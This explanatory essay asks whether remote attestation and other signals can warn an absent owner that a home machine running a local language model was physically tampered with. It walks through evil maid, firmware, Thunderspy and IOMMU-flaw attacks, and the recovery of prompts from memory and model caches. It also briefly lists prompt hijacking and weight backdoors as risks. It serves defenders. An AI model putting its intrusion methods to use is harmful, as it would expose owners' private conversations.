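# Detecting physical compromise of a home AI machine while its owner is away, and the limits of remote attestation

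## An AI machine at home and an owner who writes to it from outside

Anyone can download the weights of many large language models (the numbers that training produced) and run the smaller models on a good gaming computer. People who do this usually want privacy, since what they write to the model stays on hardware they own. To use the model away from home, an owner may leave the computer switched on and write to it from a phone. The machine then answers private messages while the house is empty. Remote attestation is a way to check a computer from a distance. The computer sends a signed report of the software it started with, and a device elsewhere compares the report with what the owner expects. The question is whether this method, alone or with other warnings, can alert an owner who is still away that somebody has entered the house and tampered with the machine.

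In January 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, discussed Confer, an AI chat service from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal. Confer encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device and, as Freedom of the Press Foundation describes it, lets people with the know-how check which code its server runs. In the thread, which the mirror site frontpage reproduces, a commenter who writes as derefr considered what "end-to-end encrypted" could mean when one party to the chat is a model. The model has to read the message to answer it, so the message must be decrypted at the model's end, just as it would be on a friend's phone. In the simplest version, that end is a workstation with strong graphics cards in the owner's home. It runs both Signal and the model, and the owner writes to it from other devices through Signal.

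Derefr argued that owning the machine is enough only for someone in "100% continuous physical possession" of it. State agents could wait for the owner to leave, enter the home, install a rootkit that reads the model's memory, and be gone by evening. Even an owner who could spot a disturbed room or an altered computer on coming home would want to know earlier, so as to stop writing to the machine. Derefr concluded that even a workstation of one's own needs attestation "and whatever else is required here", but didn't specify what else that might be.

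Here, the home machine is the computer in the owner's house that runs the model and answers messages from outside. The intruder is anyone who enters the house while the owner is away and has physical access to the machine for a limited time.

### How common the arrangement is

There is good evidence that people run models on their own hardware, but rather less that they leave the machine in an empty house and write to it from elsewhere. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes his own system in detail in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). He runs a 35-billion-parameter model on a laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 graphics card, at about 90 tokens (word fragments) a second, which he calls ideal. He uses the model through an agent, a program that lets it use tools and work through a task by itself. The agent can read his email and Signal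 messages and write to him freely, but it can write to anyone else only after he confirms.

Buterin's own system runs on a laptop that travels with him, so it doesn't quite match the case of a machine left at home. His advice to readers who can't afford one is closer. He suggests they pool money with friends, buy one powerful computer, put it somewhere with a fixed internet address, and connect to it remotely. Most of the people sharing private information with that machine would be away from it nearly all the time. Yet his list of dangers covers leaks to remote models and search engines, malicious text that hijacks the model, accidents, hidden triggers in the weights, and software bugs, but not an intruder with physical access to the machine.

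*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 there were 32,723 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and another 1,221 running llama.cpp, the engine underlying much of this software. The count is a poor estimate of how many homes have such a machine, because some of the servers are surely in offices and rented data centres, and it misses careful owners who connect through Signal or a private network. It does show that at least tens of thousands of self-run models answer requests from outside.

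### What is in the machine's memory

Model memory means the main memory and graphics memory that hold the weights, the text of the conversation and the model's working state while it runs. An intruder wants the text, since the weights are seldom secret and the owner probably downloaded them. Signal does not protect the text in memory, because its encryption ends where the message arrives and the program that runs the model needs the unencrypted words. Purpose-built private systems also decrypt text to process it. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a design in which prompts travel encrypted and the protected part of the server decrypts them for processing. Anthropic likewise describes a system meant to keep data encrypted except at the moment of processing.

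An ordinary computer has no special protection for that moment. The operating system gives each program its own region of memory and stops other ordinary programs from accessing it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation but is not subject to it. Because the kernel allocates, moves and reclaims memory, it can read all of it, and the graphics card's driver has similar access to the memory on the card. Any software that gains the kernel's privileges gets the same access. Buterin keeps his agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections the agent can use but does not protect against software running underneath the sandbox.

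The text also stays in memory after the conversation ends. Ibrahim and colleagues put a fresh random identifier into each prompt, having first checked that it appeared nowhere in the material they would search. After the model had replied, they searched the program's memory and found several plain-text copies of the prompts, left there by ordinary handling of the requests. Clearing memory afterwards removed much of this text, but not all of it. They assumed a weak attacker, an ordinary program running under the same user account on an otherwise sound operating system. An intruder with kernel privileges would find at least as much.

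In most current models, the working state includes a key-value cache, which stores numbers computed from each piece of text so far to avoid computing them again for every new word. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who holds both the cache and the model's weights can turn the cache back into the user's text, even though it looks like noise. The strongest method recovered text almost perfectly on the openly available models tested, but failed with the weights of an unrelated model. The paper focused on cloud providers, but needing the weights is no obstacle on a home machine, because they sit in the same memory as the cache.

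Some newer models, called hybrids, replace part of that cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every new token modifies. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, gave models private facts, let the conversation move on to public matters, and could still infer the facts from a small sample of the state. Their method picks out likely answers rather than recovering the text, and it is first trained on other people's labelled histories, many of which were constructed for the test. A rootkit that can read the words doesn't need either technique, but both matter to an owner who deletes the visible conversation and assumes that it has left the machine.

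### Rootkits, firmware and the start of the machine

A rootkit is hidden software with enough privilege to read other programs' memory and conceal itself. When an owner logs in from a café and requests a list of running programs, the operating system compiles the list, and a rootkit inside the operating system can leave itself out. So the owner can't use ordinary queries to determine whether the machine has a rootkit, because the operating system that handles them may be compromised.

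Firmware is code stored on the computer's main board and other components, and it runs before the operating system. An intruder who alters it may keep access to the machine even after the owner replaces the disk and reinstalls the operating system.

When the machine starts, the firmware loads a small program called the boot loader, which loads the kernel. The kernel then loads everything else, including the program that serves the model. Each stage can change what it loads, so a change to an early stage could compromise every later one. A check that begins late in the sequence is therefore only as reliable as the stages that ran before it.

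Attestation tries to get round this by recording software before it runs and can interfere. An earlier stage of start-up takes a measurement of the software, which is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a chip or a firmware component, stores the measurements and signs reports of them with a key that it does not release. A rootkit that loads and is measured at start-up cannot remove its own measurement afterwards.

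In remote attestation, the machine sends such a signed report to a verifier, the device or service that checks it against expected values. The verifier could be the owner's phone or a small rented server. It should be outside the house, because an intruder who can alter the AI machine can also alter a verifier kept there.

### Four moments

The timing of a warning matters as much as its accuracy. In the case that derefr describes, the owner leaves, an intruder enters, the owner sends the machine a private message, and the owner later returns. A warning can protect that message only if it reaches the owner before the message is sent. A warning that arrives after that but before the owner returns limits the damage to what the owner has already sent. Once home, the owner can open the case and inspect the hardware, which may yield better evidence than anything available from a distance, but by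 then it is too late to protect any of the day's messages.

Suppose the owner leaves at 8:00, an intruder enters the house at 11:00, alters the machine and leaves at 11:20, and the owner sends the machine a private message at 13:00. A verifier that requests a report every six hours, at 8:00 and 14:00, would detect the change too late to protect the message, even if it never made a mistake. One that requests a report every hour would detect the change at noon. Better still, the owner's phone could request a report just before each private message and send the message only after receiving a satisfactory one. The owner would have to wait briefly, but the machine would go unchecked only for the seconds between the report and the message.

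None of this protects what was already on the machine at E. The intruder can copy the disk or read the memory during the visit without leaving a rootkit, and a later alarm cannot undo this. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop application for chatting with local models, on Windows and Linux, as an investigator would after seizing the computer. He recovered plain-text prompt histories and detailed logs of which models had run. Ibrahim and colleagues also found applications that write prompts to disk unencrypted. Murtuza assumed a suspect who does not encrypt the disk. Encryption would help if the machine were switched off, but a machine that is on and answering messages has already unlocked its disk, so the owner's real protection for this older material is to have kept less of it.

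An alarm can protect messages sent after E, but a new message can also expose old ones. Chat programs commonly resend the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so a harmless question at one o'clock may put last month's confidences back into memory, where a rootkit that arrived at eleven can read them. An agent with access to the owner's mail is worse, because if it runs on a schedule, it will keep fetching and reading new mail whether or not the owner writes to it. On receiving a warning, an owner with such an agent must both stop writing to it and cut off its access to their accounts, using a device other than the home machine.

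### Four signals

An owner who is away can receive a pass, a failure, silence, or an alarm from a separate sensor. How much each should change the owner's mind depends on a ratio:

odds of intrusion after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if there was an intrusion ÷ chance of the signal if there was none)

A pass means that a report arrived, its signature was valid and its measurements matched the expected ones. Its value as evidence depends on what an intruder can do that no measurement records. If every intrusion spoiled the match, a pass would rule out intrusion. If half of the plausible intruders could avoid spoiling it, a pass would only about halve the odds of intrusion, and if an intruder could always avoid spoiling it, a pass would be no evidence against that intruder. Another commenter in the thread on frontpage, binary132, raised this problem with Confer. He thought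 a sufficiently skilled team with physical access to the hardware could extract the contents of memory without changing the attestation. Someone replied that preventing this is the whole selling point of protected hardware. Binary132 was not convinced, and neither of them offered evidence.

A failure is a report that arrives but does not match the expected measurements. The usual explanation is maintenance, since a new kernel or a firmware update changes the measurements just as a rootkit would. If the owner knows that no update was due, a failure is a strong reason to stop writing to the machine. When the machine updates itself at night, failures will be so frequent that the owner may learn to ignore them, which is worse than having no check because the owner still feels protected.

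Silence from the machine is a warning only if the owner has arranged to expect a message. The usual arrangement is a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals. Heartbeats stop when the power fails, the router stalls or a program crashes, and also when an intruder switches the machine off to work on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the home connection drops on one day in a hundred for ordinary reasons, that an intruder comes on one day in a hundred thousand, and that the intruder always causes an interruption. A day with silence is then about a hundred times likelier than an average day to include an intrusion, but the chance is still only around one in a thousand. Most owners would treat the silence as a false alarm. An owner with state agents for enemies would start from a higher probability, and might reasonably send the machine nothing private until they got home, since a mistaken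 suspicion would only lose them an afternoon's use of the model.

An alarm from a separate sensor, such as a door contact or a camera with its own connection, is evidence of activity in the house, not of a change to the software. A relative with a key can set it off without going near the computer, and an intruder who knows about it may be able to avoid it. Its great advantage is that it can come early. A door contact can alert the owner's phone while the intruder is still in the hall, whereas attestation can't reveal tampering until the intruder has changed something and the machine has measured the change.

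## What an intruder can do to the machine, and what each act leaves behind

Whether an owner can detect an intrusion remotely depends on what the intruder did. Some acts change software that the machine measures as it starts, while others change only the contents of memory, add hardware, or alter only the room around the machine. Physical compromise can be sorted into six kinds: altered start-up software, altered firmware, code placed in a running system through a port or expansion slot, hardware added inside the case, a device planted outside the case, and replacement of the whole machine.

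For each act, an owner who is away needs to know how long it takes, whether its effects last, what trace it leaves, and whether the machine has to restart. A restarting machine stops answering for a while, and the owner may notice that from anywhere. Much of the published research concerns laptops that are switched off or asleep in hotel rooms. The home machine is awake and answering messages, so several of the answers are different.

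### Altered start-up software

Disk encryption doesn't rule out the simplest attack, in which an intruder takes out the disk, adds a rootkit and puts it back. The program that asks for the passphrase has to run before the disk is unlocked, so it can't be encrypted itself. Micah Lee, a digital security specialist, explains in The Intercept's *It's Impossible to Prove Your Laptop Hasn't Been Hacked* that "full disk encryption" therefore usually leaves a small part of the disk readable and writable by anyone. An intruder can replace the passphrase program with one that looks the same and does something extra.

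In 2009 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska named this the evil maid attack, after a hotel maid who finds a laptop unattended, and released a working demonstration against TrueCrypt, then a popular encryption program. The intruder starts the switched-off laptop from a prepared USB stick. Within a minute or two, software on the stick alters TrueCrypt's start-up program so that it records the passphrase when the owner next types it. The intruder then comes back to collect it. Blocking USB start-up with a password doesn't prevent the attack, because the intruder can take out the disk and alter it in another computer, which Rutkowska thought would add 5 to 15 minutes.

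The intruder first has to shut down or restart a home machine that is answering messages. If its disk is unencrypted, or unlocks without any check on the start-up software, the altered software runs immediately and can install the rootkit before the intruder leaves the house. If start-up waits for a passphrase, the machine stops answering until the owner supplies it, which gives the passphrase to the altered software.

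The change is on the disk, so it survives restarts. It also leaves good evidence, because the unencrypted part of the disk no longer matches its earlier hash. Rutkowska's laboratory used a USB stick to compute such hashes, and measured start-up does a similar check remotely. Many computers also have secure boot, a firmware check that refuses to start altered software. In 2018, Lee counted Chromebooks and Windows laptops with Microsoft's BitLocker encryption as protected in this way, and MacBooks and Linux laptops as potentially vulnerable.

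Rutkowska described a fainter trace on machines where BitLocker uses the TPM. A fake password screen could capture the password but could not then start the real system. It would have to show a wrong-password message, delete itself and restart the machine. The owner's only warning would be that a password they were sure they had typed correctly was rejected once.

### Altered firmware

A small flash chip on the main board stores the start-up firmware. The Intercept describes how an intruder can switch the machine off, open the case and write to the chip directly with external equipment, because the chip cannot distinguish that equipment from its own computer. Hacking Team, an Italian company whose customers included governments, sold malicious firmware that reinfected Windows after every fresh installation.

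The work takes more preparation than the evil maid attack. Lee tried to read the firmware chip of a Lenovo laptop with a fifty-dollar external computer, a method that had worked for him on other Lenovo machines. This laptop's chip shared its power supply with the rest of the board, and the external computer shut down under the load. A problem like that on an unfamiliar board could take up an intruder's whole visit, but an intruder who knows the model in advance can buy the same board and practise.

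Altered firmware takes effect when the machine next starts and remains until someone rewrites the chip. The evidence is in the chip's contents, which are harder to read than a disk's. Lee ended up copying the firmware with software running on the laptop itself, which could not reach all of it. Every copy had a different hash because the firmware stored information about each start, so he had to compare the component programs one at a time and leave out the part that always changed. He noted that malicious firmware could supply false contents to such software, although he had never heard of any that did.

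Other components have firmware too, including the graphics card, the network card and the disk. Lee did not check any of these.

### Code placed in a running machine

Direct memory access (DMA) lets some components read and write main memory without going through the processor, which makes graphics cards and fast storage practical. An intruder who connects their own device may therefore be able to read the conversation in memory, or write a rootkit into the kernel, without knowing any password. The main defence is a hardware unit called the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which confines each device to the regions of memory assigned to it.

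Thunderbolt is a port that extends a computer's internal PCI Express connections to devices outside the case, such as external graphics cards. Intel's protection for it relied on the owner approving each new device. In *Breaking Thunderbolt Protocol Security*, Ruytenberg (2020) found seven weaknesses in this system, together known as Thunderspy. The port's controller checked its firmware's signature only when an update was installed, so firmware written directly to its chip ran unchecked. Devices identified themselves by names and numbers that were not tied to the hardware, so one device could pass for another.

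*TU/e security researchers find fatal vulnerabilities in Thunderbolt*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Ruytenberg's university in Eindhoven, reports that an intruder needs five minutes alone with the computer, a screwdriver and some portable equipment, even if the computer is locked and its drive encrypted. If the computer is locked but awake, Ruytenberg's attacks also need a Thunderbolt device that the owner has already approved, so that the intruder can copy its identity. In a house, that device may well be plugged into the machine or lying next to it. Without such a device, the intruder has to open the case, and Ruytenberg assumes that the computer is asleep. The intruder would therefore have to put the home machine to sleep, and the owner could notice that it stopped responding for a few minutes, even though it did not restart.

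Cursor also reports that the attack leaves no traces, but at least one version of it can. When Ruytenberg disabled the port's protection by rewriting its firmware, the firmware settings menu still showed the old setting, but the Thunderbolt software on Windows and a standard command on Linux both showed the real one. An owner could have found the change with either tool, unless the intruder had restored the original firmware or the new rootkit was falsifying the output. The claim is closer to true for the version that copies an approved device's identity, because copying it changes nothing on the computer.

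Thunderspy affected Windows and Linux computers whose Thunderbolt 2 or 3 ports relied on Intel's approval system. Ruytenberg was still investigating machines sold from 2019 onwards that used the IOMMU for protection instead. On macOS, the IOMMU still blocked access to memory where the hardware and drivers supported it. For the affected PCs, he recommended disabling the Thunderbolt controllers entirely in the firmware settings until a fix arrived, since an intruder could reverse any milder setting.

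The IOMMU protects memory only if it is running. *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (CERT/CC, December 2025) reported that some boards failed to start it properly early in the boot process, while their firmware indicated that the protection was active. (CERT/CC is an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, and UEFI is the modern standard for start-up firmware.) On these boards, a malicious card in an expansion slot could read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded. People buy boards of this kind to build gaming computers and workstations, so the flaw is directly relevant to home AI machines.

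| Maker and identifier | Boards known to be affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| ASUS, CVE-2025-11901 | Boards with these Intel chipsets: 400 series (B460, H410, W480, Z490), 500 series (B560, H510, Z590), 600 series (B660, W680, Z690) and 700 series (B760, W790, Z790) | Update the firmware, then set "IOMMU DMA Protection" to "Enable with Full Protection" |
| GIGABYTE, CVE-2025-14302 | Some boards; the updates cover Intel 600, 700 and 800 series, AMD 600 and 800 series, and TRX50 | Update the firmware |
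| MSI, CVE-2025-14303 | Some boards | Update the firmware |
| ASRock, CVE-2025-14304 | Some boards, including ASRock Rack and ASRock Industrial models | Update the firmware |

The details for ASUS and GIGABYTE come from their statements to CERT/CC. *ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE, MSI Boards vulnerable to pre-boot memory attacks* (Paganini, 2025) names the two ASRock subsidiaries. A brand's absence from the table doesn't mean its boards are unaffected. When CERT/CC revised its note on 22 December 2025, it listed 14 of 24 vendors as "unknown", including Dell, HP and Lenovo.

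Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi, who found the flaw, work on cheat prevention at Riot Games. Cheaters had for years been buying cards that read a game's memory directly, which Riot calls the most effective and expensive way to cheat. Hobbyists can therefore already buy the equipment, and an intruder needn't belong to an intelligence service to own it. But an intruder in somebody else's house has limited time with the machine, unlike a cheater using their own computer.

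The intruder has to restart the machine to use this flaw, because the gap closes once the operating system takes over. Anyone who opens the case while the card is still in the slot can see it. In either kind of DMA attack, code held only in memory disappears at the next restart unless it has first copied itself to the disk or into firmware. Start-up measurements may not record it, because the machine took them before the code arrived or measured the software but not the memory that the card changed.

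An unlocked machine with an administrator logged in is much easier to compromise. The intruder can install a rootkit from a USB stick like any other program, without having to defeat Thunderbolt or the IOMMU.

### Hardware added inside the case

The usual example is a keylogger, a small device fitted between the keyboard and the main board. The Intercept describes one that records a laptop's disk passphrase so that the intruder can later steal the laptop and unlock it. A keylogger is less useful against an owner who writes to the home machine from a phone, because those messages never pass through the machine's keyboard, but it would still capture a passphrase typed at home. A memory-reading card left in a spare slot, or an interposer placed between the processor and its memory modules, would be more useful to the intruder.

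To add hardware, the intruder has to open the case and will normally have to switch the machine off. The added hardware keeps working after restarts, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it. The owner could find it inside the case, but would need to know what the inside should look like to recognise it. A photograph taken in advance would help.

Software may not detect added hardware. A keylogger that only listens doesn't need to identify itself to the computer, and a card that does identify itself can be made to look like a harmless device. Ruytenberg forged Thunderbolt identities, so a computer's list of connected devices may not be an accurate inventory of its hardware. Rutkowska thought that an attacker might even replace the memory or the processor with a malicious copy, which a photograph would not reveal, but that very few organisations could afford to.

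### A device outside the case

An intruder may not need to touch the computer. A camera above the desk can record a passphrase as the owner types it, and a microphone can record what the owner says aloud to the model. A network tap between the machine and the router can copy all the traffic on the cable.

These devices capture much less from this arrangement than a rootkit would. If the owner uses Signal, a tap captures the time and approximate size of the traffic but not the words. If the owner reached the model over an unencrypted connection, the tap would capture the words too. A camera can't record a conversation that appears only on a phone in another city, though it can record a passphrase for the intruder to use on a later visit.

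An intruder can plant any of them in less than a minute and never needs to restart the machine. A device with its own power supply or battery keeps working whatever happens to the computer. Fitting a tap may interrupt the network for a few seconds. Otherwise the machine's software, firmware and components remain unchanged, and remote attestation would correctly report that. Only a search of the room, or a sensor that detected the visit, could reveal the device.

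### Replacement of the whole machine

The intruder can also take the computer and leave another in its place. In The Intercept's example, the replacement is a laptop of the same model fitted into the owner's case, with its stickers and scratches. When the owner types the passphrase, the false laptop sends it to the intruder, who has the real one and can now unlock its disk.

Swapping a home machine could take only a few minutes, but the preparation would take much longer. The intruder needs a similar computer and, for the deception to last, the model weights, conversation history and Signal account stored on the original's disk. If the disk is encrypted, switching off the original makes this data unreadable without the passphrase, so the replacement can imitate the passphrase screen but not the owner's assistant. If the disk isn't encrypted, the intruder can copy it or move it to the replacement.

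An intruder who swaps the machine for another has to take the original offline, so the owner may notice an interruption. An inspection may reveal the swap through differences in serial numbers, dust or wear. Remotely, the owner can tell the two machines apart by their TPMs, which hold different keys.

### The six kinds compared

Rutkowska's times and the five minutes for Thunderspy come from the published accounts. The other times are rough estimates that assume the intruder has prepared for the particular machine.

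| What the intruder does | Access and time | Must the machine restart? | Does it survive a later restart? | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters start-up software | Use of the machine, 1–2 minutes; 5–15 more if the disk has to come out | Yes | Yes | An interruption; changed data on the disk; a changed measurement if the machine takes one |
| Alters firmware | Open case, perhaps 10–30 minutes | Yes | Yes, and a reinstallation too | An interruption; changed contents of the chip, which software may misreport |
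| Places code in memory through a port or slot | Thunderspy: about 5 minutes, sometimes with the case open. 2025 flaw: open case and a card | Thunderspy: no, but some versions need it asleep. 2025 flaw: yes | No, unless the code copies itself to disk or firmware | Possibly a short silence, a changed port setting or a card in a slot; otherwise only the contents of memory |
| Adds hardware inside the case | Open case, perhaps 5–30 minutes | Usually, because the power is off during fitting | Yes | An interruption; the object itself; perhaps no change in software |
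| Plants a camera, microphone or network tap | The room only, from under a minute | No | Yes | The object itself; at most a few seconds without a network |
| Replaces the machine | Removal of the original, a few minutes after long preparation | The original goes offline and another starts | Yes | An interruption; different serial numbers and TPM keys |

### How often it happens

Successful covert entries are hard to count because the victims don't notice them. Lee describes in The Intercept how he tried to get around this by setting a trap. In February 2016 he bought a laptop for about $700 to use only as bait, and over the next two years he took it on three trips to Europe and five within the United States. He covered it in hacker stickers, put it in his checked luggage, and left it on the desk in his hotel rooms while he was out. He hashed the disk and the firmware's component programs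 before and after each trip and compared the results.

Lee found no tampering. American airport security had left eight notices that it had searched his luggage, so people had certainly had the chance to handle the laptop. He thought the most likely explanation was that nobody had tried. Tampering with a laptop in person may require travel, surveillance and a break-in, with a high risk of getting caught, while one person in an office can send fraudulent emails to thousands.

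Eight trips are too few to establish that the risk is small. If each trip had carried an independent 31 per cent risk of tampering, Lee would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of eight clean results, even with perfect checks. His checks covered the disk and most of the start-up firmware, but not added hardware or the firmware of other components. He also wondered whether an attacker had noticed him using a different laptop at the conferences and suspected a trap. The bait laptop was switched off throughout, so it held no conversation in memory and could not have attracted or detected an attack on a running system.

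There is little other public evidence of such attacks on travellers. In 2007 Carlos Gutierrez, then the US commerce secretary, left a computer unattended during trade talks in Beijing and afterwards suspected that someone had compromised it. Nobody has publicly confirmed or disproved this. In 2009 several US agencies advised Mark Bregman, chief technology officer of the security company Symantec, to leave his devices at home when he travelled to China. This is evidence that officials took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone had tampered with his devices.

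For homes, the clearest evidence comes from the law. Berlin's parliament debated and voted on a reform of the city's police law on 4 December 2025 (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Plenarprotokoll 19/76*, 2025). The reform came into force at Christmas, according to the legal critique *Problematische Entwicklungen im Polizeirecht* ("Problematic developments in police law"). Section 26b, which contains the power that concerns derefr, lets police secretly access a computer system and collect data from it (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, the city's official gazette, 2025). Section 26b(5) also lets them secretly enter and search the affected person's premises, so far as the operation requires it.

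heise's *Berlin*, a news report on the reform, presents secret entry as a fallback for cases in which police cannot install spyware remotely, and mentions a USB stick as one way to install it in person. The state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania already had a similar law. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, called the legalisation of police spyware a frontal attack on the security of everyone's computers, and a civil rights organisation, the GFF, said it would examine a constitutional complaint.

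According to the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, police can use this power only if they show that other ways of averting the danger or preventing the crime would be hopeless or much more difficult. They also need a court order, which lasts at most a month, though the court can extend it a month at a time. In an emergency the head of the police can give the order, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days. The court also decides which of the collected data police may use. Other sections of the law cover notifying the people affected and reporting to parliament. A notice after the operation would come too late for the owner. The law shows that police may enter a home for this purpose, but it isn't evidence that they often do. The reports to parliament may eventually give outsiders a count of how often police use the power.

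One clause allows police to access a system belonging to someone other than their target if facts suggest that the target stores relevant information there and the operation is indispensable. If friends share a machine, as Buterin suggests they might, police could therefore access it even if its owner is of no interest to them.

For most people, a stranger who breaks in to install a rootkit is probably a small risk compared with fraudulent email, malicious downloads or ordinary theft. Lee's argument about cost supports this better than his eight clean trips do. The argument is weaker for an intruder who already has a key, such as a former partner, a flatmate or a landlord. That person doesn't need to plan a break-in, may know when the owner will be out, and can come back if the first attempt fails.

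A silent machine may be stronger evidence of intrusion if its owner is a journalist, an activist or a suspect in a serious investigation, because they may face an intruder who has the resources to enter their home. In the earlier example, intrusion explained only about one silent day in a thousand. Suppose instead that police have a one-month order and will enter once, on a day the owner cannot predict, and interrupt the machine. If the connection still drops on one day in a hundred for ordinary reasons, intrusion explains about three silent days in four. The owner does not know whether such an order exists, but if they put the chance at one in a hundred for that month, a silent day means about a 3 per cent chance of intrusion.

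## What a passing attestation proves

When the home machine stops responding, the owner can only estimate the likely cause. A passing attestation report gives them evidence about the machine's software, but that evidence is only as reliable as the steps that produced it.

### How the machine records its start-up

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) is an Internet Engineering Task Force document that defines a common vocabulary for remote attestation. It describes a device in which code in read-only memory measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel. Each layer must store its measurement where the next layer can't alter it. On an ordinary PC, the first layer is the start-up firmware, which an intruder may be able to rewrite.

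The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Start-up software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, by sending a measurement that the TPM combines with the value already there:

new PCR = SHA-256(old PCR followed by the new measurement)

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Each start-up register holds 32 zero bytes when the machine is switched on. The TPM hashes those zeros together with the firmware's measurement to get the first new value, hashes that value with the boot loader's measurement to get the second, and hashes the second with the kernel's measurement to get the third. The final value therefore depends on all three measurements and their order.

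A toy version of this uses three-digit numbers. Instead of using SHA-256, it writes the old value followed by the measurement as one six-digit number, divides that by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the firmware's measurement is 412, the boot loader's is 275 and the kernel's is 630. An intruder changes one byte of the boot loader. A good hash changes unpredictably when its input does, so the boot loader's measurement might become 908.

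| Stage | Original software | One byte of the boot loader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 000412 leaves 412 | 000412 leaves 412 |
| Boot loader | 412275 leaves 514 | 412908 leaves 150 |
| Kernel | 514630 leaves 178 | 150630 leaves 083 |

The firmware and the kernel are the same both times, but the register ends at 083 instead of 178.

With the toy rule, the altered software could return the register to the value the owner expects by sending one more measurement, 926, because 083926 leaves a remainder of 178. With SHA-256, the best known way to find such a number is to guess, which would take around 2^256 attempts. Software can therefore add to the record but can't undo what is already in it. Restarting the machine clears the registers, but the machine then measures the altered boot loader again.

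Real computers spread the record over several registers. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists register 4 for the boot loader and register 5 for its configuration. openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* explains how to install a version of GRUB, the usual Linux boot loader, that also extends registers 8 and 9 with its commands and the files it reads. Those files include the kernel and the initrd, a small temporary system that runs before the main disk is available. On an encrypted machine, the initrd commonly contains the passphrase program, which is the kind of software an evil maid attack alters.

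*How to boot an encrypted system safely*, a Linux user's notes written for an older generation of TPM, points out that checking the kernel's register alone shows only that some boot loader reported loading the right kernel. An intruder could install a boot loader that records the expected kernel and loads a different one. To detect this, the owner also has to check the register that records the boot loader and the one that records the firmware that measured it.

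### How a verifier checks the record

Birkholz and colleagues' vocabulary fits the home machine quite well. The machine is the *attester*, which produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares that evidence with *reference values*, the measurements the owner expects, and produces a result. The owner is the *relying party*, who uses the result to decide whether to write. The TPM's manufacturer is an *endorser*, which vouches that a certain key belongs to one of its genuine chips. The owner also supplies the reference values and the rules for judging the evidence, jobs that a company might divide among departments.

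Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the attestation result. In the passport model, the attester gets the result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence from the attester and forwards it to the verifier. The background-check model suits this owner better, because in the passport model a compromised machine could reuse an old passing result unless the owner checked its date. Using a phone as both verifier and relying party is simpler still.

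A check then takes four steps:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it has not used before, and sends it to the home machine.
2. The TPM signs a statement of its register values that includes the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote.
3. The machine sends back the quote and its event log, a list of everything that it measured during start-up.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares the entries in the log with the owner's reference values.

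The event log has no protection of its own, so a rootkit can edit it. In the toy example, a rootkit that arrived with the altered boot loader could send the old log (412, 275, 630). The verifier would calculate 178 from these entries, but the TPM would have signed 083, so the check would fail. If the rootkit sent the true log, the calculation would match the signed value, but the entry 908 would not match the value the owner expects for the boot loader. If it sent a quote saved from the day before, the nonce would be wrong.

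Keylime, a free program for remote attestation, distinguishes the first two failures. Its *Push-Model Attestation* lists "broken_evidence_chain" and "policy_violation" as the possible reasons. The distinction could help an owner decide how worried to be. A software update the owner forgot about would normally cause a policy violation. A log that doesn't match the signed registers is harder to explain innocently, although a software bug could cause it.

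### From a pass to a decision to write

A pass establishes the following:

A passing attestation proves that something holding the expected signing key signed a set of register values after the verifier created its nonce. It also proves that the log accounts for those values and that the log's entries meet the owner's rules.

A passing attestation is limited evidence of the machine's present state. The nonce shows that the signature is new, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements may be much older. If the home machine last started on 1 March and answers a challenge on 20 March, the quote contains a fresh signature on a record from 1 March.

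To conclude that it is safe to send a private message, the owner needs six premises:

1. The first code to run measured the software honestly.
2. The signing key has not left its chip.
3. The machine measured everything that can read model memory.
4. Nothing has changed since the machine took those measurements.
5. The machine that signed the report is the one that reads the messages.
6. The verifier is sound and holds the right expected values.

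An intruder can compromise the machine without altering its start-up record by adding hardware, changing memory after start-up, or having a different machine answer. The record itself can also be unreliable if the first code to run is untrustworthy, the secret key leaks, or the verifier is flawed.

Designers of attestation systems have mostly not tried to defend against an attacker with physical access to the machine. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) reviewed protocols for internet-connected devices and found that they generally assume no physical adversary is present, because defending against one is infeasible in most situations. Keylime's *Attestation Security* assumes an attacker who controls the network and the monitored machine's files and memory, but excludes attacks that modify the TPM or another component that the rest of the system's trust depends on.

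Remote attestation therefore works best against someone who breaks in over the internet. It can still detect an intruder in the house who alters only the disk, as in Rutkowska's evil maid attack, because the unaltered firmware measures the altered boot loader. An intruder who can alter the firmware or the TPM is harder to detect.

### Whether the first code measures honestly

The TPM combines the measurements it receives but doesn't inspect the computer itself. According to Keylime, nothing in its operation ensures that those measurements describe what happened at start-up. If an intruder replaces the firmware, the new firmware can send the TPM the old firmware's measurement. It can then load an altered boot loader and send the measurement of the genuine one. Every register will have its expected value, and the TPM will sign an accurate report of those values.

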